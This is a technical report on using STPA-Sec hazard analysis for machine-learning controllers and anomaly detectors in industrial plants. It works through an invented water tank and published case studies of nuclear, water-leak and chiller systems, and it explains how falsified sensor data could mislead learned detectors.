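# STPA-Sec for machine-learning controllers and anomaly detectors in industrial automation

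## What is STPA-Sec, and what does machine learning do in a plant?

STPA-Sec is a method for working out how an attack on a control system could lead to physical harm or another loss. It is based on STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), a hazard analysis that engineers use to find out how a system could hurt people or destroy property. Most older hazard analyses look for parts that break. STPA also looks for unsafe control, meaning commands that are wrong for the plant's current state, even when every part works as designed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STPA, and *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) extended it to security.

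Machine learning is now used in the plants and power grids that such methods examine. Trained models adjust equipment, monitor sensor readings and network traffic for signs of trouble, and predict when a machine will need repair. These models all depend on data that an attacker may be able to falsify, and each operates somewhere between a measurement and a physical action.

### The parts of a control loop

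That path is usually a loop. The US standards institute NIST describes the basic form in its 2023 guide to the security of operational technology (the computers that run physical equipment). A sensor measures a physical property such as level, pressure or temperature and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a target, called the setpoint, and works out a command. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the command, which changes the process, and the sensor measures again. Each turn of the loop takes from milliseconds to minutes.

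In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs the same program over and over. Engineers traditionally write that program as explicit rules, such as "if the level is below this value, open that valve". A supervisory system collects readings from many PLCs and displays them to an operator, who changes setpoints (the values the PLCs work towards) and can take over by hand. NIST notes that control loops can also be nested, so that one loop supplies the setpoint for another. A computer that doesn't operate a valve directly can therefore still control it by choosing the PLC's setpoint.

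Operators see the plant largely through the same sensors and network that feed the PLC. If someone falsifies a reading at the sensor, both the PLC and the operator's screen receive the false value. This is one reason hazardous processes often also have a safety instrumented system, which uses separate sensors, logic and actuators to bring the process to a safe state when a measured value passes a limit. How separate this system stays during an attack depends on the design.

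### Four steps, on a small tank

The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, shows why engineers wanted a method that looks for causes beyond broken parts. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) re-examines the accident. Operators were restarting a reactor after a short maintenance stop and warming it with ethylbenzene. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst, which both designers and operators had thought impossible, and gas built up. Liquid in a separation vessel then passed its maximum level, and an automatic protection system closed the path to the flare to keep the liquid out. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could handle until the reactor exploded.

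The protection system had done what its designers built it to do. The operators had added heat when there was already too much, because they thought the reactor was starting too slowly and had no display showing how fast the temperature was rising. Leveson diagnoses the problem as inadequate control, most of which would never appear on a list of failed components.

Leveson and Thomas (2018) divide STPA into four steps in their handbook for the method. A small invented system, called the example tank, illustrates them here. The tank has a floor area of 1.5 m². Water enters at 2.5 m³/h when the inlet valve is open, and a downstream process constantly draws 2.0 m³/h. A sensor sends the PLC a level reading every minute. The PLC opens the inlet valve when the level falls to 500 mm and closes it when the level reaches 800 mm. An independent float switch, which stands in for a safety instrumented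 system, closes the valve at 1,000 mm. The tank overflows at 1,100 mm.

With the inlet open, the tank gains 0.5 m³/h over a floor area of 1.5 m², so the level rises by about 5.6 mm a minute. With the inlet closed, it falls by about 22.2 mm a minute. A normal fill from 500 to 800 mm takes 54 minutes, and draining back to 500 mm takes 13.5 minutes.

**Step one: losses and hazards.** A loss, for Leveson and Thomas, is the loss of anything that the people with a stake in the system value and refuse to give up: life, property, a clean environment, production, confidential information. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are at their worst. The distinction turns on what engineers can control. They can't choose the wind direction on the day a nuclear plant releases radioactive material, but they can do something about the release. The tank has two losses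 worth listing:

- L-1: a flood injures people or damages equipment.
- L-2: the process downstream loses its water.

And two hazards:

- H-1: the level rises above 1,100 mm [L-1].
- H-2: the tank runs empty while the process downstream needs water [L-2].

The list leaves out stuck valves and hacked sensors because they are causes, and an analyst who writes down causes at this stage will tend to overlook others that lead to the same flood. Inverting each hazard gives a constraint that the design has to enforce. For H-1, the constraint is that the level must stay at or below 1,100 mm.

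The second step is to draw the **control structure**, a diagram of controllers, the actions they issue and the feedback they receive. Controllers with more authority sit higher, so commands point down and feedback points up. In the tank example, the operator is at the top, sets the two limits and can close the inlet valve by hand. The PLC is below the operator and opens or closes the valve. Both receive the level reading. The float switch is a second controller of the same valve and has its own feedback.

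The arrows show what information can pass between the boxes, regardless of which cables or radios carry it. Leveson and Thomas stress that a command shown on the diagram may never arrive, and that feedback may be late or wrong.

Each controller also has a process model, which is the state it assumes the process is in. For the tank's PLC, this is the last level reading and a record of whether the inlet is open. For the operator, it is a mental picture based on the screen, training and how the tank behaved yesterday. A controller acts on its process model and has no other access to the water, and much of the later discussion of false data follows from this.

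**Step three: unsafe control actions.** An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in some context. There are four types. The tank gives one example of each, if the inlet stays open for as long as the PLC holds the command:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The PLC does not open the inlet when the level is below 500 mm | H-2 |
| Given | The PLC opens the inlet when the level is already above 800 mm | H-1 |
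| Mistimed | The PLC opens the inlet more than 22 minutes after the level falls past 500 mm | H-2 |
| Wrong duration | The PLC opens the inlet at 500 mm but holds it open for more than 108 minutes | H-1 |

At the speeds above, a tank at 500 mm empties in 22.5 minutes with the inlet closed and overflows after 108 minutes with it open. Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, but that claim covers only the types, and an analyst may still miss a context in which a command becomes dangerous.

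Two of Leveson and Thomas's rules are important for security. First, the context has to be the true state of the process. An analyst should write "the PLC opens the inlet when the level is above 800 mm", not "when the reading is falsely low", because the false reading is a cause and belongs to the next step. Second, a safeguard does not remove an action from the list. The float switch should stop both of the overflow cases in the table, but both stay in it because STPA assumes the worst case, and the float may jam. Leveson and Thomas add that no one would design a controller to issue a dangerous command just because a backup exists.

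In **step four**, the analyst identifies loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would issue an unsafe command or why a safe command would not take effect. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) prompts for them with unfinished sentences, along the lines of "the controller has a wrong picture of the process because…" or "the command went out but never arrived because…".

The situation in the last row of the table could have several causes. The PLC might hold the inlet open because dirt has frozen the sensor's reading at 700 mm, because a technician left the sensor in a test mode, or because an intruder on the network is replacing the true readings with a steady 700. The PLC might also send the command to close, but the valve might stick or the intruder might block the message.

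Analysts use the scenarios to write requirements. One candidate here is that the PLC shall close the inlet after 60 minutes of filling, whatever the reading, because a normal fill takes only 54 minutes. If filling began at 500 mm, this timer stops the water at about 833 mm, which avoids H-1. But with the reading still frozen at 700 mm, the PLC does not reopen the inlet, and the tank runs dry 37.5 minutes later (H-2) unless an operator steps in. Analysts repeat the four steps to deal with problems like this.

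### What changed for security

The intruder appeared late in the analysis, in a list that also included dirt and a forgetful technician. Ordinary security practice starts with the attacker. It asks who might attack, how they could get in, and where to put a barrier, so its results are only as good as the analyst's guesses about the attacker. Young and Leveson argued that security and safety specialists have the same job, which is to prevent losses, and that the analysis should start there. They shifted attention from the threat as the immediate cause to the structure that let the system drift into a vulnerable state that the threat could exploit.

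STPA-Sec changes little of the STPA procedure. Leveson and Thomas write that steps two and three are the same whether the analyst is concerned with safety, security or privacy. The first step may include losses that a safety engineer would leave out, such as leaked information, and the fourth also covers deliberate causes. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan (2019), a research group at MIT's business school, applied the steps to a fire sprinkler. The loss is a burning building, the hazard is a fire that is not suppressed in time, and the unsafe control action is starting the sprinkler too late after the controller detects smoke. The causal factor is a faulty process model, which could result from an attack or a programming mistake.

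Young has held the same position since. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) contrast "Goals and Losses First" with "Threat First" and call the first strategy and the second tactics. Leveson goes further in her 2026 article, writing that STPA does not distinguish between intentional and unintentional causes.

There is a good argument for that. The tank's timer works against both dirt and an intruder who only falsifies readings, and the engineer who specified it never had to estimate how likely either one was. But an intruder, unlike dirt, can wait until the operator is away, then freeze the level sensor and block the float switch on the same afternoon. An intruder who can rewrite the PLC's program can also delete the timer. To decide which combinations are worth spending money to prevent, someone still has to ask what an attacker could reach and change. That is threat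 analysis, done later and with a shorter list of things to protect. Young and Leveson themselves presented STPA-Sec as an addition to traditional security methods, which seems the safer claim.

STPA's advantage over older methods at finding problems is less certain than its developers sometimes suggest. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more. Leveson is more careful in a later account, where she writes that very few scientific comparisons exist with HAZOP, the standard method of the process industry, in which a team works through possible deviations from the intended operating conditions. Many of the published ones compare HAZOP experts with STPA beginners. The comparison she rates highest involved a carbon dioxide removal system at a fertiliser plant. An expert HAZOP team had produced 436 actions before the plant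 started up, but had missed a requirement to shut off a gas supply valve during a trip (an automatic shutdown). The omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. The case is telling, but it concerns safety and involved no attacker. STPA is also less common in the process industry than in aviation, defence and car-making, so there is less experience with it in the plants this report covers than its general reputation suggests.

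### Three jobs for a trained model

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, sorts the uses of AI by level in the Purdue model, a common map of industrial networks. Sensors and actuators are at level 0, local controllers such as PLCs at level 1, supervisory systems at level 2 and site-wide systems at level 3, with the business networks above. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3. Large language models are typically used on the business networks, perhaps with data exported from the plant.

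The first of the three jobs is control. Here CISA lists some modern PLCs that run small, pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads or keeping equipment in a known safe state. A learned controller in the full sense is a trained model whose output sets valves, pumps, breakers or setpoints, directly or through another controller. On the example tank, a model might raise and lower the PLC's two limits through the day to match expected demand. The PLC would still open and close the inlet by its old rule, but with limits set by the model instead of a person.

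A learned detector is a model that engineers train on plant or network data to flag departures from normal behaviour or signs of an attack. It does not control equipment directly. CISA places such detectors in local controllers, in the supervisory system, where they warn operators of early equipment trouble, and on the business network, where they combine plant and office data to look for threats. A detector that reads sensor values and one that reads network messages can give different results for the same event. For example, if an intruder sends well-formed commands from a stolen account, the commands may look normal on the network but cause an unusual water level.

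Predictive maintenance is the slowest of the three. A model takes months of data from the historian, the database that stores a plant's past readings, and estimates when a piece of equipment will need attention. A planner receives the estimate as a recommendation. This is also a form of control. Thomas's diagram of an example chemical plant includes a maintenance manager who sets schedules and priorities and maintenance workers who replace parts, with the same command and feedback arrows as everyone else. A repair that comes too late is a mistimed control action. If a model predicts that the tank's inlet valve will last another year and it jams open next month, the water rises just as it would after a bad command from the PLC.

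Designers choose which boxes and arrows a trained model should occupy in the control diagram, and a large part of the risk depends on that choice. Some weaknesses are present wherever the model is placed. CISA warns that attackers can manipulate the data, the models or the software around them to cause wrong outcomes or bypass safety measures. It also lists drift, in which a model loses accuracy, even without an attack, as the plant moves away from the conditions in its training data.

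### From a residual to an alarm

Many learned detectors work by prediction. Engineers record a period of normal operation and train a model to predict the next reading from earlier readings and the positions of valves and pumps. In service, the detector subtracts the predicted value from the reported one. The difference is the residual:

residual = reported value − expected value

The detector raises an alarm when the absolute value of the residual exceeds a fixed threshold. Engineers usually set the threshold by running the model on normal data held out from training and choosing a value that few of the resulting residuals exceed.

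The example tank hardly needs machine learning, because simple arithmetic gives the expected level, which is 5.6 mm above the last reading with the inlet open and 22.2 mm below it with the inlet closed. A trained model is useful for a real process, which may have dozens of interacting variables and no convenient formula, but the alarm works the same way. Suppose the threshold is 10 mm, the last reading was 700 mm and the inlet is open, so the detector expects 705.6 mm. A reported level of 704 mm leaves a residual of −1.6 mm and raises no alarm, while 740 mm leaves a residual of 34.4 mm and triggers it.

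A detector can raise a false alarm when nothing is wrong, as when a wave in the tank lifts one reading by 12 mm, or it can miss a real fault. If the sensor freezes at 700 mm while the tank is filling, then every minute the detector expects 705.6 mm, receives 700 mm and computes a residual of −5.6 mm, which is inside the threshold. The true level keeps rising and reaches the float switch after 54 minutes. If the float switch fails, the tank overflows 18 minutes later. Had the valve been set so that the tank was draining when the sensor froze, the residual would have been 22.2 mm and the detector would have raised an alarm within a minute.

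Lowering the threshold to 5 mm lets the detector catch the frozen sensor either way, but it also makes the detector report every ripple above 5 mm. A lower threshold leaves less room for drift too. If the process downstream began to draw 2.2 m³/h, every residual would shift by about −2.2 mm, and a detector with little margin would start to raise false alarms about a healthy tank. Engineers can instead add up residuals over several minutes, so that small errors in the same direction accumulate while ripples cancel out. This helps with the frozen sensor, but it delays the alarm for some events and adds another setting to choose.

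An anomaly detector balances two error rates. The false alarm rate is the share of normal readings that raise an alarm, and the missed detection rate is the share of abnormal readings that do not. Some researchers count whole events instead of single readings, which can change the figures a lot. Even a low false alarm rate can produce many alarms. A sensor that takes one reading a minute takes 1,440 a day, so a rate of 0.1 per cent gives about 1.4 false alarms a day from one sensor and about 144 from a hundred. CISA counts alarm errors among the risks of AI in plants because they distract operators, add to their mental load and can cause needless downtime.

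Missed detections and false alarms both belong in step four of STPA. A missed detection is missing feedback, so the operator has no reason to close the inlet by hand. A false alarm is wrong feedback, and its effect depends on what the alarm can trigger. If it only lights a lamp, the operator loses a few minutes, but if it closes the inlet and no one reopens it, a tank operating normally at 700 mm is empty in 31.5 minutes.

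## Where does a learned component belong in the control structure?

A false alarm can waste a few minutes of an operator's time or empty the example tank, depending on where the detector's output goes. An analyst has to draw that connection in the control structure before looking for unsafe control actions.

A model's position on the network does not reliably indicate its authority in the control structure. *In-Situ Model Validation for Continuous Processes Using In-Network Computing* (2025) describes CIVIC, a check for a water treatment plant that compares the plant's behaviour with a model. CIVIC runs on a network switch between the plant's PLC and the computer that controls the process. The switch only labels and forwards messages, and in the experiments it worked on recorded traffic that the researchers played back from another machine, so it had no authority over the plant. If engineers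 programmed the control computer to discard messages labelled as abnormal, the same switch would determine which readings the controller received.

### Five placements of one detector

The residual detector for the example tank can go in five places: in the feedback path, beside the operator as an adviser, above the valve as a controller, inside the PLC as its process model, or outside the loop as a monitor. Its 10 mm threshold is the same in all five.

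The table compares the placements in two events, both starting with the tank level at 700 mm. In the first, which involves no attack, the tank is filling when the downstream process stops drawing water. The level then rises by 27.8 mm a minute instead of 5.6 mm, and the sensor reports it correctly. In the second, the inlet is closed and the tank is draining when an intruder on the network replaces the level reading with a steady 450 mm. The table gives the outcomes if the float switch fails and nobody reopens a valve that the detector has closed.

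| Placement | Where the detector's output goes | The draw stops | An intruder reports 450 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | Nowhere | PLC closes the inlet at 811 mm | Overflow after 72 minutes |
| Feedback path | To the PLC and the screen, in place of odd readings | Overflow after 14 minutes | PLC works from predicted levels |
| Adviser | To the operator, as an alarm | PLC closes the inlet at 811 mm | Overflow after 72 minutes unless the operator steps in |
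| Controller | To the inlet valve, as a command to close | Inlet closes at 728 mm; tank runs dry 33 minutes after the draw resumes | Tank runs dry after 32 minutes |
| Process model | Into the PLC's own estimate of the level | Overflow after 14 minutes unless the operator steps in | PLC works from predicted levels |
| Outside monitor | To a log or a remote security team | PLC closes the inlet at 811 mm | Overflow after 72 minutes unless someone calls the control room |

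A detector in the feedback path receives the sensor's readings and sends a level to the PLC and the operator's screen. When a reading differs from the expected level by more than 10 mm, the detector sends the expected level instead and predicts the next one from it. The detector issues no commands, so step three gains no new rows, but the PLC's existing rows now have different causes. The false 450 mm reading can no longer open the inlet, because the detector rejects it. But the detector also rejects the true readings when the draw stops, so the PLC keeps receiving a level that rises by only 5.6 mm a minute. By the time this predicted level reaches 800 mm, the tank has been overflowing for several minutes.

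An engineer might fix this by having the detector reject at most three readings in a row and after that pass on whatever the sensor reports. The PLC would then close the inlet at 811 mm, as it does with no detector. But the intruder would only have to keep up the false reading for three more minutes to get it past the detector.

As an adviser, the detector doesn't change the PLC's readings but sends alarms to the operator, who can close the inlet by hand. This removes the scenario in which rejecting true readings causes an overflow, but adds scenarios involving the operator's responses to alarms. The intruder's first false reading gives a residual of −250 mm and triggers a clear alarm. A minute later, the detector starts from 450 mm with the inlet open and predicts 455.6 mm. It receives 450 mm, and the alarm clears. The operator then sees no alarm and a low tank being filled, which looks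 normal. The alarm should therefore stay on until somebody acknowledges it, and show the last level from before the jump.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems, including a model being designed in the Netherlands to give early warning of sepsis in premature babies. They point out that an AI component can control a process or be controlled by one, so an analyst can't assume that the model belongs at the top of the control structure.

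A detector becomes a controller when it gets its own command arrow to the inlet valve. Step three then needs rows for the detector itself, such as closing the inlet at a normal level and keeping it closed until the tank is empty. Leveson and Thomas note that a control structure can also reveal two controllers that send conflicting commands to the same component with no way to resolve the conflict. This drawing has that problem, because at 500 mm the PLC commands the valve to open while the detector commands it to stay closed. The table is written as if the detector's command overrides the PLC's, but the designer has to make that choice deliberately.

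A detector placed inside the PLC is no longer a separate box in the control structure. The PLC acts on the detector's predicted level, and a reading corrects the prediction only if the two are within 10 mm. The arithmetic is the same as when the detector sits in the feedback path, but the operator's screen still shows the raw readings, so someone can see the water rising quickly when the draw stops and close the valve. If the intruder reports 450 mm, the PLC continues to act correctly on its own estimate as long as that estimate stays accurate.

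That may not be long. If the draw rises to 2.2 m³/h just as a fill begins at 500 mm, with the false reading still in place, the PLC fills for 54 minutes and drains for 13.5, as before, but the true level falls by 150 mm every cycle. In the fourth cycle, the PLC closes the inlet at a true level of 230 mm, when the false reading is 800 mm. The tank runs dry about nine minutes later, nearly four and a half hours after the draw rose.

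A learned model can also be part of the control algorithm, which chooses a command based on the state supplied by the process model. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (2025) proposes a pump scheduler that uses a trained model's advice to handle uncertain water use, energy prices and carbon intensity. The scheduler must also keep storage tanks at safe levels. One of the paper's examples is a conference centre whose tank also supplies the fire protection. The analysis of a learned process model covers wrong estimates of the tank level, but here the scheduler may leave too little water for a fire even when the estimate is right.

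The outside monitor receives a copy of the readings and sends nothing back, so it can't open or close the inlet at a bad moment or mislead the operator with bad advice. It also doesn't stop the overflow. Leveson and Thomas list feedback to someone who can't act on it among the flaws that become obvious once the control structure is drawn. In practice, a security analyst would probably phone the control room, which makes the monitor a slow adviser. The analyst would have 54 minutes before the water reaches the float switch to call and convince an operator whose screen shows a low tank.

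### A hazard called "AI software failure"

*Application of STPA Methodology to Safety Analysis of Operation Automation System* (Kwon, Kim and Koo, 2020) examines a learned controller under development at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute to automate the startup and shutdown of a nuclear plant. A rule-based expert system follows the written operating procedures, and a recurrent neural network, a type of model that processes readings in sequence, takes over where the outcome depends on an operator's experience. The network handles the formation of a steam bubble in the pressuriser, the vessel that regulates reactor coolant pressure, as the plant leaves cold shutdown. The prototype runs on a simulator of a pressurised water reactor.

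Kwon and colleagues list five hazards. Four describe the plant: a release of radioactive materials, a reactor temperature that is too high, equipment operating beyond its limits, and a reactor shutdown. The fifth is "AI software failure".

STPA's definition of a hazard excludes software failure because it is a cause, like the stuck valve left off the tank's list of hazards. Leveson and Thomas give "brake failure" as an example of the same mistake. Listing software failure is also too narrow, since a network can reproduce its training perfectly and still issue the wrong command for the plant's state, without anything a programmer would call a failure. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* gives a chemical example in the expected form, where catalyst is in the reactor while no water is flowing through the reflux condenser. An engineer can check the plant for that state,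 whatever caused it.

The same confusion carries over into step three. Kwon and colleagues derive unsafe control actions only for the fifth hazard. Their entries include "insufficient learning data", errors in the training data, poor testing, and a second computer that doesn't take over when the first breaks down. Rismani and colleagues divide an unsafe control action into five parts: the controller, the type of action, the action itself, the context and the link to a hazard. The entry on insufficient data includes no controller at the plant, no command and no context. It may explain why the network gives a bad command, so it belongs in step four. One entry, the failed switch from automatic to manual operation, comes close to the proper form but omits the plant state in which that failure would be dangerous.

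Kwon and colleagues trace excess reactor temperature to all four of their losses, including injury and contamination, but they trace "AI software failure" only to equipment damage and lost generation. Because the network has a hazard to itself, nothing in the published table connects its commands to temperature or pressure, the variables it controls. A well-formed row might read: "The network keeps the pressuriser heaters on when coolant pressure is already above the limit for that stage of startup." (This row is an illustration and does not come from the study.) From it, analysts could ask which pressure readings the network receives, what the expert system does at the handover, and whether the operator has a separate gauge.

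The requirements are weaker as well. Kwon and colleagues conclude that sufficient learning data are required and that the data should contain no errors. Nobody can test whether the data are sufficient without knowing what they must be sufficient for. The heater row implies that the training runs must include approaches to the pressure limit. Kwon and colleagues also require computer redundancy, which helps when a machine breaks down. But if the network wrongly keeps the heaters on, a second computer running the same network on the same readings will do so too.

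The study was a short pilot that printed only part of its table, and in 2020 it had little earlier work to follow. It also did not consider an attacker. Adding one leaves the heater row unchanged but lengthens the list of causes. An intruder could falsify the pressure reading, which would mislead both redundant computers at once, or block the switch to manual operation when the operator needs it. The second case is likely to stay relevant. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, do not expect fully autonomous control in nuclear plants soon, given how conservative the industry is.

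### Leak detection with a manager in the loop

*A Case Study on Risk Analysis of Leak Detection System Using STPA* (Kim, Ahn and Im, 2024) avoids the worst of these problems by choosing a better control action. The study, from South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association, analyzes a system that detects leaks in buried water mains. Sensors measure vibration, a server combines the readings with map data from the national geographic information system, and a deep-learning model in an "analysis service" classifies each case as a certain leak, a suspected leak or normal. A manager sees the result on a dashboard and decides whether to send people to search the site.

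The model is therefore an adviser, and the control action is the manager's field search. Four unsafe control actions follow:

- The manager does not search when there is a leak that needs detection.
- The manager searches too late for such a leak.
- The manager searches when the leak is real but the reported location is wrong.
- The manager searches when any leak is too small to need detection.

Each unsafe control action has a controller, an action and a context in the real pipe. The hazards are weaker because Kim and colleagues define them as a missed leak and a false detection, which are errors of the detection system. A hazard such as "water escapes from a main while no repair is under way" would describe the water network itself and would also cover a leak that the model reports correctly but the manager ignores. Their analysis still covers that case at step three because of the control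 action they chose.

Kim and colleagues derived 170 loss scenarios from the four actions. The analysis service accounts for 68 (40 per cent), compared with 19 for the communications server. Sixty-one scenarios involve a flawed control decision, 32 a wrong control input and only six the corruption or loss of feedback. These counts depend on how finely the analysts divided each part, so they are a poor guide to likelihood. Kim and colleagues used them to decide where to look next, which seems reasonable, and tested the model and its data.

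The model was 99.2 per cent accurate on the ordinary test data and 60.86 per cent accurate on altered test data. Normal cases made up 51 per cent of the whole dataset, so if the altered data had the same mix, a model that labelled every case normal would have scored only about ten points lower. The drop shows that the model is fragile, but not what an attacker could achieve, because the paper does not explain how the testers altered the data. Accuracy also counts all errors equally, although their consequences differ. A leak classified as normal leads towards the first unsafe control action and a loss of supply, while a sound pipe classified as a leak leads to an unnecessary excavation.

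The paper's example scenarios all start with honest mistakes. An attacker can introduce new causes for the same four actions. This report adds the attacker's column below.

| Unsafe control action | Cause given by Kim and colleagues | Cause an attacker could add |
|---|---|---|
| No search | The model overfits its training data and misses the leak | False vibration data make a leaking pipe look normal |
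| Late search | No example given | Held-back messages, or so many false alarms that the real leak waits its turn |
| Search in the wrong place | Test data that were not independent hid the model's errors | Altered map data send the crew to the wrong street |
| Needless search | Too little training data | False vibration data make a sound pipe look like a leaking one |

The altered map is the most instructive of these, because the crew digs in the wrong place even if the model classifies every sound correctly, so improving its accuracy would not help. The attacker can also combine two rows to keep the crew busy in one district while water escapes in another. CSET's *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* describes both tactics in general terms, with falsified data that hide an attack from a learned detector or set off false alarms.

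Some attackers could evade a detector without falsifying sensor data. Stahlhofen, Artelt and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Leakage Detectors in Water Distribution Networks*, consider an adversary who looks for the "least sensitive point", where the largest undetected leak could occur. They express the search as a mathematical problem and solve it with three algorithms on two benchmark networks. Encrypting the sensor data would not remove this weakness, because the attacker changes only the location of the leak. The designer has to find that point first and cover it, perhaps with another sensor or regular inspections.

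That possibility also changes step one of STPA-Sec. A file that combines pipe maps, sensor positions and the detector's results would help anyone making such a search, and CISA warns that a central store of operational data can help attackers plan a more targeted physical effect. An analyst could therefore list disclosure of that file as a separate loss, alongside the interrupted supply and the wasted money.

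### Training as a second loop

The reactor study put poor training data in the wrong row, but poor training data is a legitimate concern. The people who choose the data, train the network and decide that it is ready all affect how the plant behaves, yet the usual diagram of sensors, controllers and operators has no box for them.

Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, argue for adding the development process to the control structure, because the root cause of a model's failure may be in its data, architecture or training, where observing the running system won't reveal it. They narrowed 144 papers on STPA and machine learning to 31 that actually combined the two. Only two of the 31 modelled the development process, both for autonomous vehicles. The other 29 began their analysis once the system was in service.

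The DeepSTPA extension represents a model's life cycle as a series of control loops, from data preparation through training and evaluation to deployment. Developers are the controllers, their choices are control actions, and test results are feedback. Problems in service can lead the analyst back to an earlier stage. In the worked example, an automatic emergency brake for a car, one unsafe control action is a developer's incomplete reward function, the formula that scores the model's behaviour during training. If the formula omits a secondary goal, the model may learn behaviour that doesn't meet it.

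On the example tank, the second loop would have an engineer at the top. The engineer picks the training period, sets the threshold and releases the detector, and receives test results and alarm records in return. The missing data can now be described in a row that names a controller, an action, a context and a hazard: "The engineer releases the detector for use in the feedback path when the training data contain no period in which the draw stopped [H-1]." This row explains the 14-minute overflow in the table of placements. A second row would cover an engineer who doesn't retrain the model after the draw rises to 2.2 m³/h. The loop also gives an attacker another target, because falsified historian data would corrupt both the training set and the test results the engineer relies on.

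The full method is harder to justify than the extra loop. Qi and colleagues claim that ordinary STPA cannot identify unsafe actions in development unless someone models that stage. This is true almost by definition, but an analyst can model development within ordinary STPA, and Leveson and Thomas already count development processes, maintenance and regulation as forms of control. DeepSTPA also analyses the individual layers of the network, where its "unsafe control actions" include a filter size that is too large. Filter size is a design property that involves no command or plant state, so treating it as a control action repeats the reactor study's mistake at a finer scale. A plant that buys a finished detector may also have no access to its layers.

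The evidence that DeepSTPA improves on STPA is also limited. Qi and colleagues, who developed DeepSTPA, compared the methods on six attributes and rated STPA's coverage of hazards as partial and DeepSTPA's as comprehensive. They based these judgements on a single published example and did not use an independent team or count the problems each method found. They do report that DeepSTPA takes more time and is harder to use. For most plants, adding one control loop that includes the vendor and the engineer who accepts the model would probably provide much of the benefit.

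### The gap in published analyses

Autonomous vehicles are the most common application in the survey, followed by ships, robots and drones. The closest to the process industry is a study of an emergency shutdown system for transferring liquefied natural gas between ships. Five of the 31 papers consider security as well as safety, four of them on road vehicles and one in aeronautics.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an STPA-Sec analysis of a learned detector in an industrial plant or power grid. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) partly explains this gap by noting that hazard analysis is slow and needs expertise that developers often lack. It also reports that, outside established safety-critical fields such as autonomous vehicles, studies of machine learning mostly discuss the potential of hazard analysis without carrying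 one out.

Several related studies each cover part of the problem. *RL-STPA* (2026) reinterprets STPA's steps for control policies learned from rewards (reinforcement learning). *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines a neural-network controller with a separate safeguard on its commands, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the risk that people lose control of AI systems. In the nuclear field, Idaho National Laboratory (INL) includes a reliability analysis for control systems with machine learning in its research on digital controls. *Hybrid Modelling for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Boerjan, Schivo and Maathuis) covers both attacks on industrial equipment and learned detection, but it combines the detector with attack trees, which start from an attacker's goal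 rather than a loss and break that goal into steps.

The closest match is *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, by Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025). They draw control structures for devices that contain trained models and ask how false data injection could harm a patient. The assumed attacker leaves the model unaltered and sends it false measurements through something connected to the device, such as a glucose meter, camera or phone. They examined 15 devices by hand and judged 11 susceptible, with possible consequences from loss of vision to death. That figure comes from a review of known weaknesses and possible attack routes and is not a count of successful attacks.

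A glucose meter feeding a model that recommends an insulin dose has much the same structure as a level sensor feeding a detector that advises an operator, so an analyst could reuse most of the diagram. The share of susceptible devices doesn't carry over to industrial processes, which usually have many sensors whose readings must agree and often a separate safety system. An intruder who falsifies one measurement may therefore still have several others to deal with.

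## What have security analyses of water, power and nuclear systems found?

Published security analyses of plants mostly examine controllers that don't use machine learning, but the control structures in these analyses still show where a learned component would fit and what it could change.

The analysts chose STPA-based methods partly because the usual process-safety methods tend to leave out attacks. In *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks*, Wright, Everett and colleagues (2025) explain that analysts often discard a scenario that needs several independent events, or the failure of a very dependable safeguard, because it is so unlikely by chance. If the example tank's level sensor froze on one day in a thousand and its float switch independently jammed on one day in a thousand, both would fail on the same day about once in 2,700 years, but an intruder might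 cause both failures deliberately.

### A chiller and its critical speeds

Khan and Madnick (2020), in *Cybersafety Analysis of Industrial Control Systems*, examined a chilled-water plant at a facility that also supplies its buildings with electricity and steam. They used cybersafety, their own refinement of STPA-Sec, and reported finding no earlier detailed application of STPA-Sec to an industrial control system. The plant has 14 chillers, and the analysis focuses on the electric centrifugal ones, in which a motor-driven compressor pumps refrigerant to draw heat out of the water. The two losses to be prevented are damage to critical equipment and a failure to supply chilled water.

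Each of these chillers has a PLC that compares the water temperature with its setpoint and calculates a compressor speed. A variable frequency drive, the electronics that regulate the motor, runs the compressor at that speed. The levels above the PLC are a plant-wide control system, the operator, the plant engineer, the managers and the regulators.

Khan and Madnick list ten unsafe control actions for the command "increase compressor speed". If the PLC gives the command before the lubricating oil is ready, friction can destroy the compressor in a few minutes. If it gives the command when the pressure difference across the compressor is too high, the gas can flow backwards and rock the rotor against its bearings. One of the ten is a failure to speed up when the water is colder than the setpoint. This appears to be reversed, because a chiller needs to work harder when the water is too warm.

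They trace the causes of one of the ten, in which the PLC does not increase the speed when the compressor is at a critical speed. The machine resonates at a critical speed, and the vibration damages its bearings and shaft. Engineers normally program the drive to skip these speeds. The drive at this plant also accepted changes to its critical-speed settings over the network, so an intruder could alter them and leave the motor running at a damaging speed.

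In the published table, the PLC's process model has only two values for motor speed, "within limits" and "outside limits". A critical speed can lie well inside the normal range, so a controller using this model would treat it as safe.

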